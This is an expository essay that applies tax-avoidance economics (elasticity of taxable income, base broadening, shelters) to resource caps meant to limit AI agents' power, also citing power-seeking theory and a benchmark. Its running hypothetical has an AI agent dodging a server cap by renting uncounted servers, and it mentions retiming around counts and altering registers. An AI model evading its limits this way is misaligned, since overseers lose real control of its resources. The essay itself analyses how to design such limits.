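# Tax base broadening as a model for resource limits on AI agents

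## Tax elasticities and power proxies: the background

Tax base broadening means applying a tax to more kinds of income, usually by ending deductions, exemptions and shelters. Economists have studied its effects closely since the 1980s, and many now think that the amount of tax avoidance in a country depends partly on how its law defines income. A similar problem of definition comes up with AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, often with access to money, computers and software tools. One way to keep such an agent from becoming too powerful is to limit the resources it may hold. Whoever writes the limit has to define a resource, much as a legislature has to define income, and the agent can then respond to the definition.

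Suppose an AI agent owns forty servers and its company caps ownership at ten. The agent gives up thirty, rents twenty-four from a cloud provider and does without the other six. The number of servers it owns has fallen by 75%, but the computing power it can use has fallen by only 15%. The company could now lower the cap to five, which would probably lead to more renting, or it could count rented servers toward the cap. Lowering the cap corresponds roughly to raising a tax rate, and counting rented servers to broadening the tax base. Public finance has decades of evidence on that choice, but tax economists had people and firms in mind, so each application to AI agents is an extrapolation that needs its own argument.

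### Rate, base and elasticity

The base of a tax is what is taxed, and the rate, t, is the share of it the government takes. Suppose an employee receives $100,000 a year in pay, including $20,000 of health insurance that the law excludes from the base. At a 30% rate, the employee owes $24,000 on the remaining $80,000. If the base included the insurance, a 24% rate would raise the same amount, provided the employee didn't change anything in response.

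The income left outside the tax base can be very large. In *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax*, Feldstein (1999) started from a US Treasury estimate that exclusions and deductions reduced individual income tax revenue by $388 billion in 1993. He divided this by the average marginal tax rate and concluded that roughly $1,500 billion had stayed outside the base, equal to more than 60% of the income inside it. That figure still omits benefits that no official list includes, such as a larger office in place of higher pay.

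Of course employees do change things when the rate changes. A taxpayer deciding whether to report another dollar cares about how much of it is left after tax, which is 1 − t, the net-of-tax rate. The elasticity of taxable income is the percentage change in reported taxable income when the net-of-tax rate changes by one percent. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, a survey of the field, define it with a formula that comes to this, if z stands for reported taxable income:

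e = [(1 − t) / z] × [dz / d(1 − t)]

If the employee's tax rate rises from 30% to 37%, the net-of-tax rate falls by 10%, from 0.70 to 0.63. With no response, taxable income would stay at $80,000 and the tax bill would be $29,600. If e is 0.25, taxable income falls by about 2.5%, to $78,000, and the bill is $28,860. If e is 1, taxable income falls to about $72,000 and the bill is $26,640, so more than half of the expected extra revenue is lost.

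Feldstein's estimate used the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28%. Between 1985 and 1988, the net-of-tax rate for taxpayers in the highest bracket rose by 42.2%, and their taxable income, adjusted for changes in the law, rose by 44.8%. For the next group down, the increases were 25.6% and 20.3%. The top group's net-of-tax rate therefore rose by 16.6 points more and its taxable income by 24.5 points more. Dividing the second difference by the first gives an elasticity of 1.48. Two other comparisons between groups gave 1.25 and 1.04.

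This method's weak point is its assumption that, without the tax cut, incomes in both groups would have grown at the same pace. Top incomes in the United States were also growing faster than the rest in those years for other reasons, and later work with better data found much smaller elasticities. The published version of the survey by Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2012) puts the best available estimates between 0.12 and 0.40 and says there is no convincing figure for the long run. Recent estimates still vary a good deal. *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation* (Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026) studied a Norwegian tax cut and found labour supply elasticities of about 0.1 for middle earners, rising to around 0.45 for high earners. For company profits, *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (Agostini, Asatryan and colleagues, 2026) used tax returns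 from sixteen countries and found elasticities from 0.08 to 1.9, with an average of 0.79.

How high a rate can go before it becomes self-defeating follows from e. Revenue from a flat tax is R = t × z. A small increase in the rate, dt, brings in an extra z × dt on the income that taxpayers already report. It also lowers the net-of-tax rate by dt, so that reported income shrinks by e × z × dt / (1 − t), and the government loses t on each dollar of the shrinkage. Together:

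dR = z × dt × [1 − e × t / (1 − t)]

Revenue stops rising when the bracket reaches zero, that is, when t / (1 − t) = 1 / e. Solving for t gives the revenue-maximising flat rate:

t* = 1 / (1 + e)

With e at 0.25, t* is 80%, and with e at 1 it is 50%. Feldstein's estimate of 1.48 would put it at about 40%. The formula treats e as constant across tax rates, which is a strong assumption when the rate in question is far from any that people have faced. The formula also gives a ceiling rather than a recommendation, because near t* the government imposes large losses on taxpayers for hardly any extra revenue.

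Most income taxes have several brackets, and for the top one the formula becomes 1 / (1 + a × e), where a describes how incomes are spread out above the threshold. Saez and colleagues used a value of 1.6 for the United States in their 2009 version. Raising the top rate collects more only on income above the threshold, but a rich taxpayer's whole income may respond, so the ceiling is lower than for a flat tax. With a at 1.6 and e at 0.5, the ceiling is 55.6%.

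### Why the cause of the response may not matter

Taxpayers lose more from a tax than the government collects. If someone turns down overtime because of the tax, they go without the pay and the government collects no tax on it. Economists call this extra loss the deadweight loss, or excess burden. For a long time they measured it from labour supply alone, and since most people barely change their hours when taxes change, the loss looked small. Arnold Harberger's classic 1964 estimate was about 2.5% of the revenue from a tax on labour income.

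Feldstein, who had set out his case in a 1995 working paper, thought that this missed most of the loss. In his model a taxpayer with wage w divides a unit of time between work and leisure, L. The earnings can go to ordinary consumption, C, to pay in untaxed forms such as health insurance, E, or to deductible spending such as mortgage interest, D. The budget is

C = (1 − t) × [w(1 − L) − E − D]

and the expression in square brackets is taxable income. Dividing both sides by 1 − t gives

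C / (1 − t) = w(1 − L) − E − D

At a 30% rate, then, a dollar of ordinary consumption costs the taxpayer $1.43 worth of leisure, insurance or mortgage interest. The terms on which the taxpayer can swap leisure for insurance, or insurance for mortgage interest, are the same as they would be without the tax. An income tax therefore works like a sales tax on ordinary consumption, and an economist can treat everything else as one composite good. It is enough to know how far people move out of ordinary consumption and into the composite. The change in taxable income gives exactly that, even where no one can put a figure on the nicer offices. The resulting approximation is

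deadweight loss ≈ ½ × e × z × t² / (1 − t)

For the employee with $80,000 of taxable income and a 30% rate, the loss is about $1,290 if e is 0.25, or 5% of the tax paid. If e is 1, the loss is about $5,140, or 21%. Here e is the compensated elasticity, which excludes the effect of being poorer after tax. Saez and colleagues assume that effect is zero. Feldstein used an elasticity of 1.04 in a simulation built on more than 100,000 tax returns and estimated a loss of as much as 30% of revenue, over ten times Harberger's figure. Feldstein's figure is proportional to e, so the lower elasticities estimated later would reduce it by the same proportion.

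At a 30% tax rate, an employee saves 30 cents for every dollar removed from taxable income. The employee could work a little less, giving up a dollar of pay for free time they value at, say, 80 cents. They could also take the dollar as a better insurance plan, or pay an accountant to reduce their taxable income. They will use the cheapest methods first and continue with each until the last dollar removed costs 30 cents in lost enjoyment or fees. At that point, the last dollar of extra leisure and the last dollar of extra insurance are each worth 70 cents to the employee, so each wastes 30 cents. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, derives the same condition for any decision a taxpayer can make, showing that at the best choice, the cost of removing one more dollar equals the marginal tax rate.

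On this argument, whether people work less or shelter more income makes no difference to a tax's efficiency. The result was surprising in the 1990s and very useful in practice, since tax returns record taxable income but not effort or perks. It assumes that taxpayers choose sensibly and adjust a little at a time. Kopczuk points out that a firm which changes its whole legal form for tax reasons is not making a small adjustment. The result also assumes a fixed tax base. Feldstein notes that his formula measures the loss from changing the tax rate, not from changing the list of deductions. That restriction matters a great deal if the elasticity depends on the list, as later work argues.

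### Working less, renaming, retiming and hiding

Even if the cause of a response doesn't affect the efficiency calculation, economists still want to know what taxpayers are doing. A real response is a change in the underlying activity, such as working fewer hours or saving less. Avoidance is a legal change of form that lowers the taxable amount but leaves the activity largely intact, such as taking pay as insurance. Evasion is illegal and typically means leaving income off the return. Retiming moves a transaction to a year when the tax on it is lower.

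In *Tax Systems* (2002), Joel Slemrod concludes from the American tax changes of the 1980s that timing responds most to taxes. Next come income shifting and the other financial changes that he calls "renaming", and real decisions about work, saving and investment respond least. Investors changed their timing in 1986, for example, when they hurried to sell before the top rate on capital gains rose from 20% to 28% at the start of 1987. Slemrod also reports a small response in the date of death around changes in the estate tax, though some of this may be a change in the date that families report. He treats evasion separately, partly because it is hard to observe. The US tax authority estimated at the time that about 15% of the tax due went unpaid.

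Later evidence mostly supports the ordering, at least for the rich. Saez and colleagues reviewed the main American tax reforms since 1980 and found that the strong responses among top earners were all in timing or avoidance. They found no compelling evidence that top earners changed their real activity. The evidence covers a few years after each reform, so slow effects on careers or wealth accumulation may not show up in it.

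The elasticity is therefore the sum of a real part and an avoidance part. In the earlier example, the employee's taxable income fell by $2,000 when the net-of-tax rate fell by 10%. If $500 of this came from shorter hours and $1,500 from a switch into untaxed insurance, then about 0.06 of the total elasticity of 0.25 is the real part and about 0.19 is the avoidance elasticity. An economist who sees only the tax return can calculate the total but not the two parts.

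The agent with the server limit could respond in analogous ways. Getting by with six fewer servers is a real response, and renting twenty-four is avoidance. Altering the register would be close to evasion. The agent could also change its timing, by finishing its heaviest computing before the rule took effect or by handing servers back just before each count.

### Income that reappears and costs that are transfers

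Feldstein's argument assumes that a dollar that leaves the income tax base isn't taxed elsewhere, but often it is. For example, a business owner whose personal tax rate goes up may keep profits inside a company, where they fall under the corporate tax. In *Methodological Issues in Measuring and Interpreting Taxable Income Elasticities* (1998), Slemrod warned economists to look for such offsets in other tax bases and in other years. Almost three decades later, Kopczuk still regards the failure to do so as the biggest weakness of the empirical work. He writes total revenue as t × z + O, where O is all the other tax the same person pays. The response of z alone therefore doesn't capture the full change in revenue, and data linking people's tax returns to the accounts of the businesses they own are hard to get.

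Saez and colleagues, in the 2009 version, show how much can depend on whether the missing income is taxed elsewhere. They take a top rate of 35%, an elasticity of 0.5 and their value of 1.6 for a. If the missing income goes untaxed, raising one more dollar of revenue costs taxpayers an additional 76 cents. If taxpayers respond to the income tax in the same way but half of the missing income turns up in another base taxed at 30%, the additional cost falls to about a third of a dollar, and the revenue-maximising rate rises from 55.6% to 62.2%.

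The deadweight loss from sheltering income also depends on whether its cost to the taxpayer is a transfer to someone else. Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, starts with the case of a fine. A taxpayer who faces a 40% rate and doesn't mind risk will hide income until the expected penalty on the last dollar reaches 40 cents. The fine is a cost to the taxpayer, but the government receives it, so the country is no poorer and the hiding by itself causes no deadweight loss. The same holds for private transfers, as when an executive takes pay in the form of a company car and has to share it with colleagues.

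Chetty shows that when sheltering involves both real waste and transfers, the excess burden depends on a weighted average of the elasticities of taxable income and total earned income. The weight on taxable income, μ, is the share of the marginal cost of sheltering that is real waste. Feldstein's formula corresponds to μ = 1. Suppose the taxable income elasticity is 0.5, the earned income elasticity is 0.1 and μ is a quarter. If people shelter only a small part of what they earn, the excess burden is about what Feldstein's formula would give for an elasticity of 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2. Chetty's illustrative calculations suggest that for some kinds of sheltering the waste could be around a tenth of the 40 cents that Feldstein's formula implies. The published version of 2009 adds that some people overestimate what sheltering would cost them, which also makes the social cost differ from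 the tax rate.

This weakens the case for low top tax rates, because a large elasticity made up of fines and perks is less harmful than it looks. Governments still need the taxable income elasticity to predict revenue, as Chetty notes. But estimating the harm from a tax also requires knowing the composition of the response, which Feldstein's argument had made irrelevant.

### Power and the things that stand for it

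A tax authority loses the same revenue on a missing dollar whether the taxpayer worked less or bought insurance. A company that limits its agent collects nothing from the servers and presumably wants to restrain the agent's power, so the composition of the reduction matters from the beginning. Doing without a server lowers the count by as much as renting one does, but the rule's entire benefit comes from the six servers the agent does without. The rule failed to restrain its use of the twenty-four it rents.

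The formal notion comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with so many goals, and a person in physical restraints has little of it. To make this exact they use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, its actions fix the probabilities of where it goes next, and a reward function R assigns a value to each state. For a given R, the optimal value V*(s) is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Power is roughly the average of this optimal value over many possible reward functions:

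POWER(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With ten such options, it would have 10/11. POWER rises with the number of options, but each new option adds less.

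No one can measure POWER directly in a working AI agent. To calculate it, a designer would need to list every state the agent could reach, know the probability of every move between them, and then find the best possible behaviour for each of a vast number of goals. Turner and colleagues note, about a closely related quantity, that computing even one optimal policy is hard. The result also depends on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal is to stay in a dead end, the dead end has the greatest POWER. The theory also describes agents that act optimally, which trained systems do not, and Turner and colleagues leave extending it to such systems for later work.

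Designers therefore use a power proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for power, such as money, compute or the number of available tools. This is reasonable up to a point, because these resources help with most goals and a computer can track them. A resource-based limit is a cap or a charge on the proxy.

Evaluators already use resources in this way. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put AI models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them routine maintenance jobs. They set out the minimum resources and permissions each job required, and treated anything the model acquired beyond that as a sign of power-seeking. A model asked to create a user account with read-only access would be flagged if it also gave itself unrestricted control of the machine. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the rate of power-seeking, corrected for excessive flagging, was between zero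 and about 5% per model. Comparing resources with need is better than simply counting them, because a big job may require a lot of computing. But the comparison also requires judgement. Azarm and colleagues had other AI models decide what each job required, found that they flagged too readily, and used human ratings to correct the results.

Two more quantities describe how well a limit fits an agent. Coverage, written b, is the share of the agent's useful resources that the limit counts. In the server example, b was 1 when the agent owned everything it used. After the agent adjusted, only ten of the thirty-four servers it used were on the register, so b fell to about 0.29, though the company's rule had not changed. Leakage is the share of a fall in counted resources that uncounted ones make up. Here the agent had 30 fewer counted servers and replaced 24 of them with uncounted ones, so leakage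 was 80%. At that level, the company has to take five servers off the register to reduce the agent's total by one.

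## Why the avoidance elasticity is partly a policy choice

In the server example, the agent could get around the cap by renting servers because the company had decided to count only those it owned. Tax law contains many similar decisions. An employee can take pay as untaxed insurance only while the legislature leaves insurance out of the tax base. If the legislature taxed it, an employee with the same tastes would have one fewer way to respond to a higher rate, and an economist would probably measure a lower elasticity. A government that faces a lot of avoidance therefore has to decide whether to lower the rate or change the base.

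### Okun's leaky bucket

In 1975 the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. The leak represents the deadweight loss, and economists disagree about its size. Slemrod (1998), in *How costly is a large, redistributive public sector?*, compares two estimates. Feldstein put the extra loss to taxpayers at $1.65 for each additional dollar of revenue. Austan Goolsbee, who thought that much of taxpayers' response was only a change of timing, put it at 20 to 25 cents, which Slemrod found more plausible. The bucket loses 62% of the water on Feldstein's figure and at most 20% on Goolsbee's.

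Estimates of how strongly people respond to taxes are usually used to decide how much to redistribute. The more that is lost through these responses, the less redistribution is worth its cost. *Fixing the leak in Okun's bucket* (Slemrod, 1994) extends the standard income tax model by letting the government control avoidance at some cost, but not the response of labour supply. This matches practice, since a legislature can end a deduction or pay for more auditors but can't do much about how people value their free time. Because controlling avoidance costs money, the best policy usually leaves some of it in place, and the government should stop where spending another dollar would reduce the losses by less than a dollar.

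Slemrod used a simple example to show that a government can badly misjudge how progressive its taxes should be if it overlooks its ability to reduce avoidance. He concluded that a government wanting more tax from the rich should consider a broader base and stricter enforcement, either instead of higher rates or together with them.

Closing tax shelters could make raising revenue much less costly. In an example from the survey by Saez and colleagues, with a top rate of 35% and an elasticity of 0.5, each extra dollar of revenue cost taxpayers 76 cents beyond the dollar itself. If the government closed enough shelters to bring the elasticity down to 0.2, the same formula would give 21 cents. The share of taxpayers' loss that never reaches the government would fall from 43% to 17%, with no change in the tax rate or in anyone's willingness to work.

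Repairs work by making avoidance more expensive. Slemrod and Yitzhaki explain in *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (1999) that government policy affects the private cost of each method of reducing tax in many ways besides the tax rate. Suppose the rate is 30% and clients use a scheme for which an accountant charges 20 cents per dollar removed from taxable income. If a new reporting rule raises the accountant's costs and the fee goes up to 35 cents, clients will stop using the scheme, even though the tax rate hasn't changed.

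### A model in which the base fixes the elasticity

Slemrod and Kopczuk's 2002 paper, *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income*, models a government that chooses the tax base as well as the rate. Everyone works a fixed amount, so nobody can respond to a tax by working less. People earn different incomes and spend them on a very large number of goods. The government charges everyone the same lump-sum tax, T, which becomes a payment to each person if it is negative. It then taxes the remaining income at the rate t but allows a deduction for spending on certain goods. The share of spending that gets no deduction is b, the coverage of the tax.

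Slemrod and Kopczuk assume people have Cobb-Douglas preferences, so each person spends a fixed share of their budget on each good, whatever its price. If the price doubles, they buy half as much. Let M be income after the lump-sum tax. A person spends (1 − b) × M on deductible goods and has a taxable income of b × M. If an employee's M is $100,000 and b is 0.8, they spend $20,000 on deductible insurance and have $80,000 of taxable income.

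The tax rate doesn't appear in either amount. The employee reports $80,000 whether the rate is 20% or 40%, because two effects cancel out. A higher rate makes insurance cheaper relative to ordinary consumption, which encourages the employee to buy more of it, but it also makes the employee poorer, which leads them to buy less of everything. The compensated elasticity measures only the first effect, for a taxpayer who receives just enough untaxed money to be as well off as before the rate changed.

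With these preferences, a person's wellbeing is proportional to M × (1 − t)^b. The exponent is b because the tax raises the cost of only that share of spending. Now let the net-of-tax rate fall by 1%:

- The employee's wellbeing falls by about 0.8%, so their spending power has to rise by 0.8%, from $100,000 to $100,800, to make up for it.
- The employee still devotes a fifth of this to insurance, which rises from $20,000 to $20,160.
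- Their earnings haven't changed and the compensation is untaxed, so the extra $160 of deductions reduces taxable income from $80,000 to $79,840.
- That is a fall of 0.2%, and the compensated elasticity is 0.2.

For any value of b, a 1% fall in the net-of-tax rate raises deductible spending by b% of (1 − b) × M. Taxable income falls by the same amount, and dividing by taxable income gives the elasticity:

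e = [b × (1 − b) × M] / [b × M] = 1 − b

If the legislature made half of the insurance taxable, b would rise to 0.9 and the elasticity would halve to 0.1, even though the employee's tastes hadn't changed. If b were 1, there would be nothing untaxed to buy and the elasticity would be zero. In practice it would stay above zero, because no government can tax free time. The formula also depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption. If goods are closer substitutes, the elasticity also varies with the tax rate, but it still falls as the base widens.

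It is debatable whether this response counts as avoidance. The employee works as much as before but takes more pay in an untaxed form, which looks like avoidance. But Slemrod and Yitzhaki use the term only for actions that leave a person's consumption unchanged, so under their definition, ending up with more insurance and fewer restaurant meals is a real response. Under either label, the elasticity depends on the tax base, even though in this model it comes entirely from what people like to buy.

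### When a wider base is worth its cost

Even if a wider base always lowers the elasticity, the cost of administration, A(b), keeps the government in the model from taxing everything. The tax authority has to value each benefit it adds to the base and then check what people report. Slemrod and Kopczuk assume that it starts with the goods that are cheapest to tax, so each further extension costs more than the last. They acknowledge that a complete base might be cheaper to run than one with exceptions, since nobody would have to decide what falls under an exception, but they leave that possibility aside.

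A single deduction illustrates the benefit. Suppose the tax rate is 40% and the employee buys $1,000 of deductible insurance. The deduction saves them $400 in tax, so the insurance costs them $600 of take-home pay. If the government ends the deduction, an employee with Cobb-Douglas preferences still spends $600 but now gets $600 of insurance, and the government collects $400 more.

The employee's loss is smaller than the government's gain. They bought some of the insurance only because it cost them 60 cents on the dollar, and they don't much miss the part that was worth barely more than 60 cents to them. Adding up the losses as the price rises from 60 cents to a dollar gives 600 × ln(1/0.6), or about $306, where ln is the natural logarithm. The government could compensate the employee in full and still have about $94 left, the amount the deduction had wasted.

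The same calculation for any tax rate gives the gain per dollar of spending that the government brings into the base. The government should keep widening the base until the cost of a further extension equals this gain:

A′(b) = [t + (1 − t) × ln(1 − t)] × (Y − T)

Here A′(b) is the cost of extending the base a little further, and Y is average income. The logarithm is negative, so the second term in the bracket reduces the total. The bracket is about 0.02 at a 20% tax rate and about 0.09 at a 40% rate. If average income after the lump-sum tax is $100,000, one more percentage point of coverage brings $1,000 of spending per person into the base. This is worth doing if it costs less than $94 per person a year at a 40% rate, or less than $21 at a 20% rate. Doubling the rate from 20% to 40% therefore makes the extension more than four times as valuable. For low rates the bracket is close to half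 the square of t, so it grows much as the deadweight loss does.

Most of the gain comes from the fall in the elasticity. By Slemrod and Kopczuk's formula, with b at 0.8, the fall accounts for about 86% of the gain at a 20% tax rate and 95% at a 40% rate. At a 60% rate its share is above 100%, so widening the base would do more harm than good if the elasticity stayed the same.

It follows that a society that cares more about equality should choose both more redistribution and a wider tax base, and therefore have a lower elasticity. Where a wide base is expensive to maintain, a society should have a narrower base and less redistribution, even if its citizens care about equality just as much.

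Other policies, such as more audits or a stricter rule about which businesses may be taxed as part of their owners' personal income, can also lower the elasticity. By Slemrod and Kopczuk's approximation, reducing the elasticity by a given percentage is worth that percentage of the deadweight loss, provided the elasticity doesn't depend on the tax rate. For the employee with $80,000 of taxable income, a 30% rate and an elasticity of 0.25, the loss was about $1,290 a year. An audit programme that cut the elasticity by a tenth would be worth about $129 a year for each such employee. To find the net benefit, the government would have to add any revenue the audits raised directly and subtract their cost and the trouble they caused.

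### Treating the present elasticity as fixed

Suppose a government has inherited a narrow tax base, and the elasticity is high partly for that reason. Its economists estimate the elasticity correctly and advise the government to redistribute less. They are right as long as the base stays as it is. But if the government could widen the base at a reasonable cost, the best policy might involve more redistribution than it started with, and the economists' advice would move it in the wrong direction. Slemrod and Kopczuk show that this can happen in their model.

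Even a government that considers widening the base will underestimate the benefit if it assumes the elasticity will stay the same, and it may still redistribute too little. From some starting points in the model, however, the standard analysis recommends more redistribution than the best combination of rate and base would involve.

The macroeconomist Robert Lucas made a related criticism in 1976, arguing that economists can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from behaviour under the old one, because people adapt to the policy. Slemrod and Kopczuk go further, since in their model a government may change the tax base in order to change how people respond. Congress cut the top rate and broadened the base in 1986, then raised top rates in 1990 and 1993. Slemrod and Kopczuk speculate that if the 1986 reform had lowered the elasticity, which is an empirical question, the later increases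 would have been a sensible response. They add that many other things influence tax legislation.

Kopczuk still held this view in 2025, writing that the elasticity of taxable income is not a structural parameter, meaning that it depends on more than people's preferences and the technology outside the tax system. It therefore can't be used alone to compare a rate cut with, say, a new audit programme. Hemel and Weisbach (2020), in *The Behavioral Elasticity of Tax Revenue*, propose a broader measure for that purpose. It covers changes in rates, base and enforcement, and captures how each affects the real resources available to society, with the costs of administration and compliance included.

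### Real work, avoidance and bargaining

People in the 2002 model respond to taxes in only one way. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2011) divides the response of top earners into three parts, each with its own elasticity. The real elasticity is e₁, and the avoidance elasticity, which here includes changes in timing, is e₂. The bargaining elasticity, e₃, covers executives' efforts to get paid more without producing more. Executives have a stronger reason to push for a raise when the top rate is low, because they keep more of it.

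Piketty and colleagues regard a large avoidance elasticity as a sign of a badly designed tax system. A very high top rate is counterproductive in such a system, but they recommend reducing the avoidance with a broader base, better enforcement and equal tax rates on different forms of income. The real elasticity is harder for policy to change because it reflects how people feel about work and consumption. They accept that this is a difference of degree, since some avoidance is very hard to prevent and government policy can dampen some real responses.

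Their formula for the top rate extends the formula for a top bracket, 1 / (1 + a × e). The Pareto parameter, a, equals z / (z − z₀), where z is the average taxable income of people in the top bracket and z₀ is the threshold where the bracket begins. It is 1.5 if the average is $900,000 and the threshold is $300,000. That is about the American value. In continental Europe and Japan, where incomes are less concentrated at the top, it is closer to 2. The government taxes sheltered income at a lower rate, s.

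Now let the government raise the top rate by a small amount, dt. It gains (z − z₀) × dt on income above the threshold. Taxable income falls by e × z × dt / (1 − t), and the government loses t on every dollar of the fall. But part of the missing income, a fraction e₂ / e, reappears in the shelter and pays s there. The top rate raises the most revenue when the gain equals the net loss:

z − z₀ = z × (t × e − s × e₂) / (1 − t)

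Dividing both sides by z and solving for t gives the best top rate:

t* = (1 + s × a × e₂) / (1 + a × e)

Suppose the Pareto parameter is 1.5, the real elasticity is 0.2, the avoidance elasticity is 0.3 and there is no bargaining. If sheltered income is untaxed (s = 0), the best top rate is 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.5), or 57%. The rate would be the same if the total elasticity of 0.5 were all real. This is Feldstein's result again, and Piketty and colleagues agree that it holds when the government can do nothing about the shelters.

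If the government taxes sheltered income at the same rate as other income, nobody has a reason to shelter anything. Only the real elasticity remains, and the best top rate becomes 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.2), or 77%. If it taxes sheltered income at only 20%, the best top rate is about 62%. A top rate of 65% is therefore too high when shelters are untaxed, but the government could raise it by 12 points if it taxed sheltered income at the full rate.

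Adding 0.2 and 0.3 to get 0.5 is accurate only if people shelter little of their income. Otherwise the real elasticity has to be multiplied by the ratio of real income to taxable income before the two are added. If a quarter of real income is already in shelters, that ratio is 4/3, the total elasticity is 0.57 and the best rate before reform is 54%. Both rates are also upper limits, because the formula gives no weight to an extra dollar for top earners, and a government that cared somewhat about their losses would choose a lower rate.

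Bargaining raises the best top tax rate. When an executive bargains for a raise without producing more, the money comes from other people, and a higher tax rate discourages this. With no avoidance, the formula becomes (1 + a × e₃) / (1 + a × e). Piketty and colleagues prefer a real elasticity of at most 0.2, no avoidance and a bargaining elasticity of at least 0.3, which gives a top rate of 83%. The total elasticity is still 0.5, but the best rate is 26 points higher than if all of it were real.

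The figure of 83% is much less certain than the formula. To separate bargaining from real work, an economist needs to know what executives produce, which is far harder to find out than what they report to the tax authority. Piketty and colleagues' main evidence, which they describe as suggestive, is that countries that cut their top rates saw large increases in top incomes but no faster growth. The effect can also reverse when executives are underpaid. In one of their illustrations, Japanese executives are paid only half of what they produce, and the best top rate falls from 67% to 33%.

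Piketty and colleagues' estimate of zero for avoidance refers to the long-run rise in American top incomes. That rise looks almost the same when capital gains, a traditional place to shelter income, are included throughout. It should look much smaller if it had mainly been income coming out of shelters. However, capital gains aren't the only shelter, and they accept that avoidance can be large in the short run. The avoidance elasticity of 0.3 in the example above is therefore an illustration, and the actual figure will differ between countries and periods.

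### What the government has to be able to see

Governments sometimes have a good reason to set different tax rates, and the case for equal rates assumes that they don't. Piketty and colleagues extend their model to labour income and capital income, which may respond to taxes to different degrees. Suppose the real elasticity is 0.2 for labour and 0.5 for capital, and top earners receive an average of $900,000 of each, with the top bracket for labour income starting at $300,000. If nobody could relabel one kind of income as the other, the best rates would be 77% on labour and 67% on capital. If relabelling were effortless, the government could still collect a lot of tax, but it would have to tax both at the same rate, and the best choice would be about 70%.

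Slemrod and Kopczuk also assume that everyone has the same tastes. In their model, ending a deduction for insurance therefore affects people in proportion to their income, but in reality it would hurt some people much more than others with the same pay. Kopczuk's earlier *Redistribution when Avoidance Behavior is Heterogeneous* (2001) allows people of equal earning ability to differ in how much tax they avoid. Taxable income may then be a useful sign of who needs help, and the best tax system may keep some avoidance schemes that look wasteful. Neither model includes politics, although Piketty and colleagues note that lobbyists often defend particular tax shelters fiercely.

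The most important assumption is that the government can observe and tax whatever it adds to the base. In the 2002 model, the government pays the administrative cost and then taxes every good in the base perfectly. Nobody hides a purchase or disguises it as something else, and the list of goods is fixed, so nobody invents a new one to escape the tax. Piketty and colleagues derive the 77% rate under the even stronger assumption that the government can change the tax on shelters at no cost.

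Some avoidance exists only because of how the law is written. If fringe benefits are exempt, a legislature can end the exemption, and employers already know what they provide. Other avoidance exists because the government can't see the income, as with small businesses that deal in cash or money held offshore. Redefining taxable income does little by itself to reduce this kind. Piketty and colleagues think that a modern economy could eliminate most avoidance at the top with enough international cooperation, since banks and firms record nearly all large transactions. They think much of it would remain in a developing country with many small informal businesses.

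A company that extends its agent's cap to rented servers would face the same difficulty. It would have to find out about the rentals, and if the agent made them through an account the company didn't know about, the new rule wouldn't change the count. In the tax example, if the government could see only enough to remove half of the avoidance elasticity of 0.3, the total elasticity would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and the best top rate would be 66% instead of 77%.

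## Evidence that broader tax bases reduce avoidance

The benefits of a wider base depend on people responding less to tax rates when they have fewer ways to avoid tax. Testing this requires taxpayers who face different tax bases as well as different rates, and the American tax reforms of 1981 and 1986 created many. Kopczuk (2003), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, used both reforms to estimate how that elasticity varies with the deductions a taxpayer can claim. The paper, published in a journal in 2005, is the closest empirical counterpart to the model he had built with Slemrod.

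### Kopczuk's test on American tax returns

Kopczuk used US tax returns from 1979 to 1990 that follow the same people from year to year, and compared each person's income with their income three years later. He kept people who were in the data in 1979 and had the same marital status as in that year, and he dropped those over 65 and a few other groups. This left 41,442 comparisons, 28,025 of them for married people.

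For each return he calculated the deductible share, d, which is the share of reported income that deductions and other exclusions remove from the tax base. Coverage is therefore 1 − d. Americans can either itemise their deductions, listing them one by one, or take a fixed standard deduction. The standard deduction doesn't count toward d, since taxpayers can't adjust it. In 1985, the 39% of taxpayers who itemised had an average d of 0.28, while the rest had an average of 0.02.

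Earlier studies had estimated a single elasticity, but Kopczuk let it depend on d:

ln B = e₀ × ln(1 − t) + β × d × ln(1 − t) + other terms

Here B is all the income that people had to report throughout the period, apart from capital gains. The elasticity is e₀ + β × d, where e₀ is the elasticity without deductions and β measures how quickly the elasticity rises with d. If β were zero, the tax base wouldn't affect the elasticity. The equation has no separate term for the deductible share because a deduction is worth nothing to someone with a tax rate of zero. Kopczuk estimated the equation on three-year changes so that fixed differences in how much people earn cancel out.

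The actual changes in d and t would be misleading, because people choose their deductions and a raise can push them into a higher bracket. Kopczuk therefore predicted how d and t would have changed for each person if their behavior had stayed the same. He adjusted their first-year income and deductions for inflation and applied the tax law of three years later. He used these predicted changes as instruments, so the regression relies only on the part of the actual changes that they account for.

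For example, suppose a couple itemise their deductions, earn $50,000 and have $4,000 of medical bills. Before the 1986 reform they could deduct whatever exceeded 5% of their income, which was $1,500. The reform raised the threshold to 7.5%, so they could deduct only $250. The predicted change in d includes this cut but excludes anything the couple did in response. Another couple with the same income and no medical bills would have had a similar change in their tax rate but no such change in d. Such differences let the regression separate the effect of the base from the effect of the rate.

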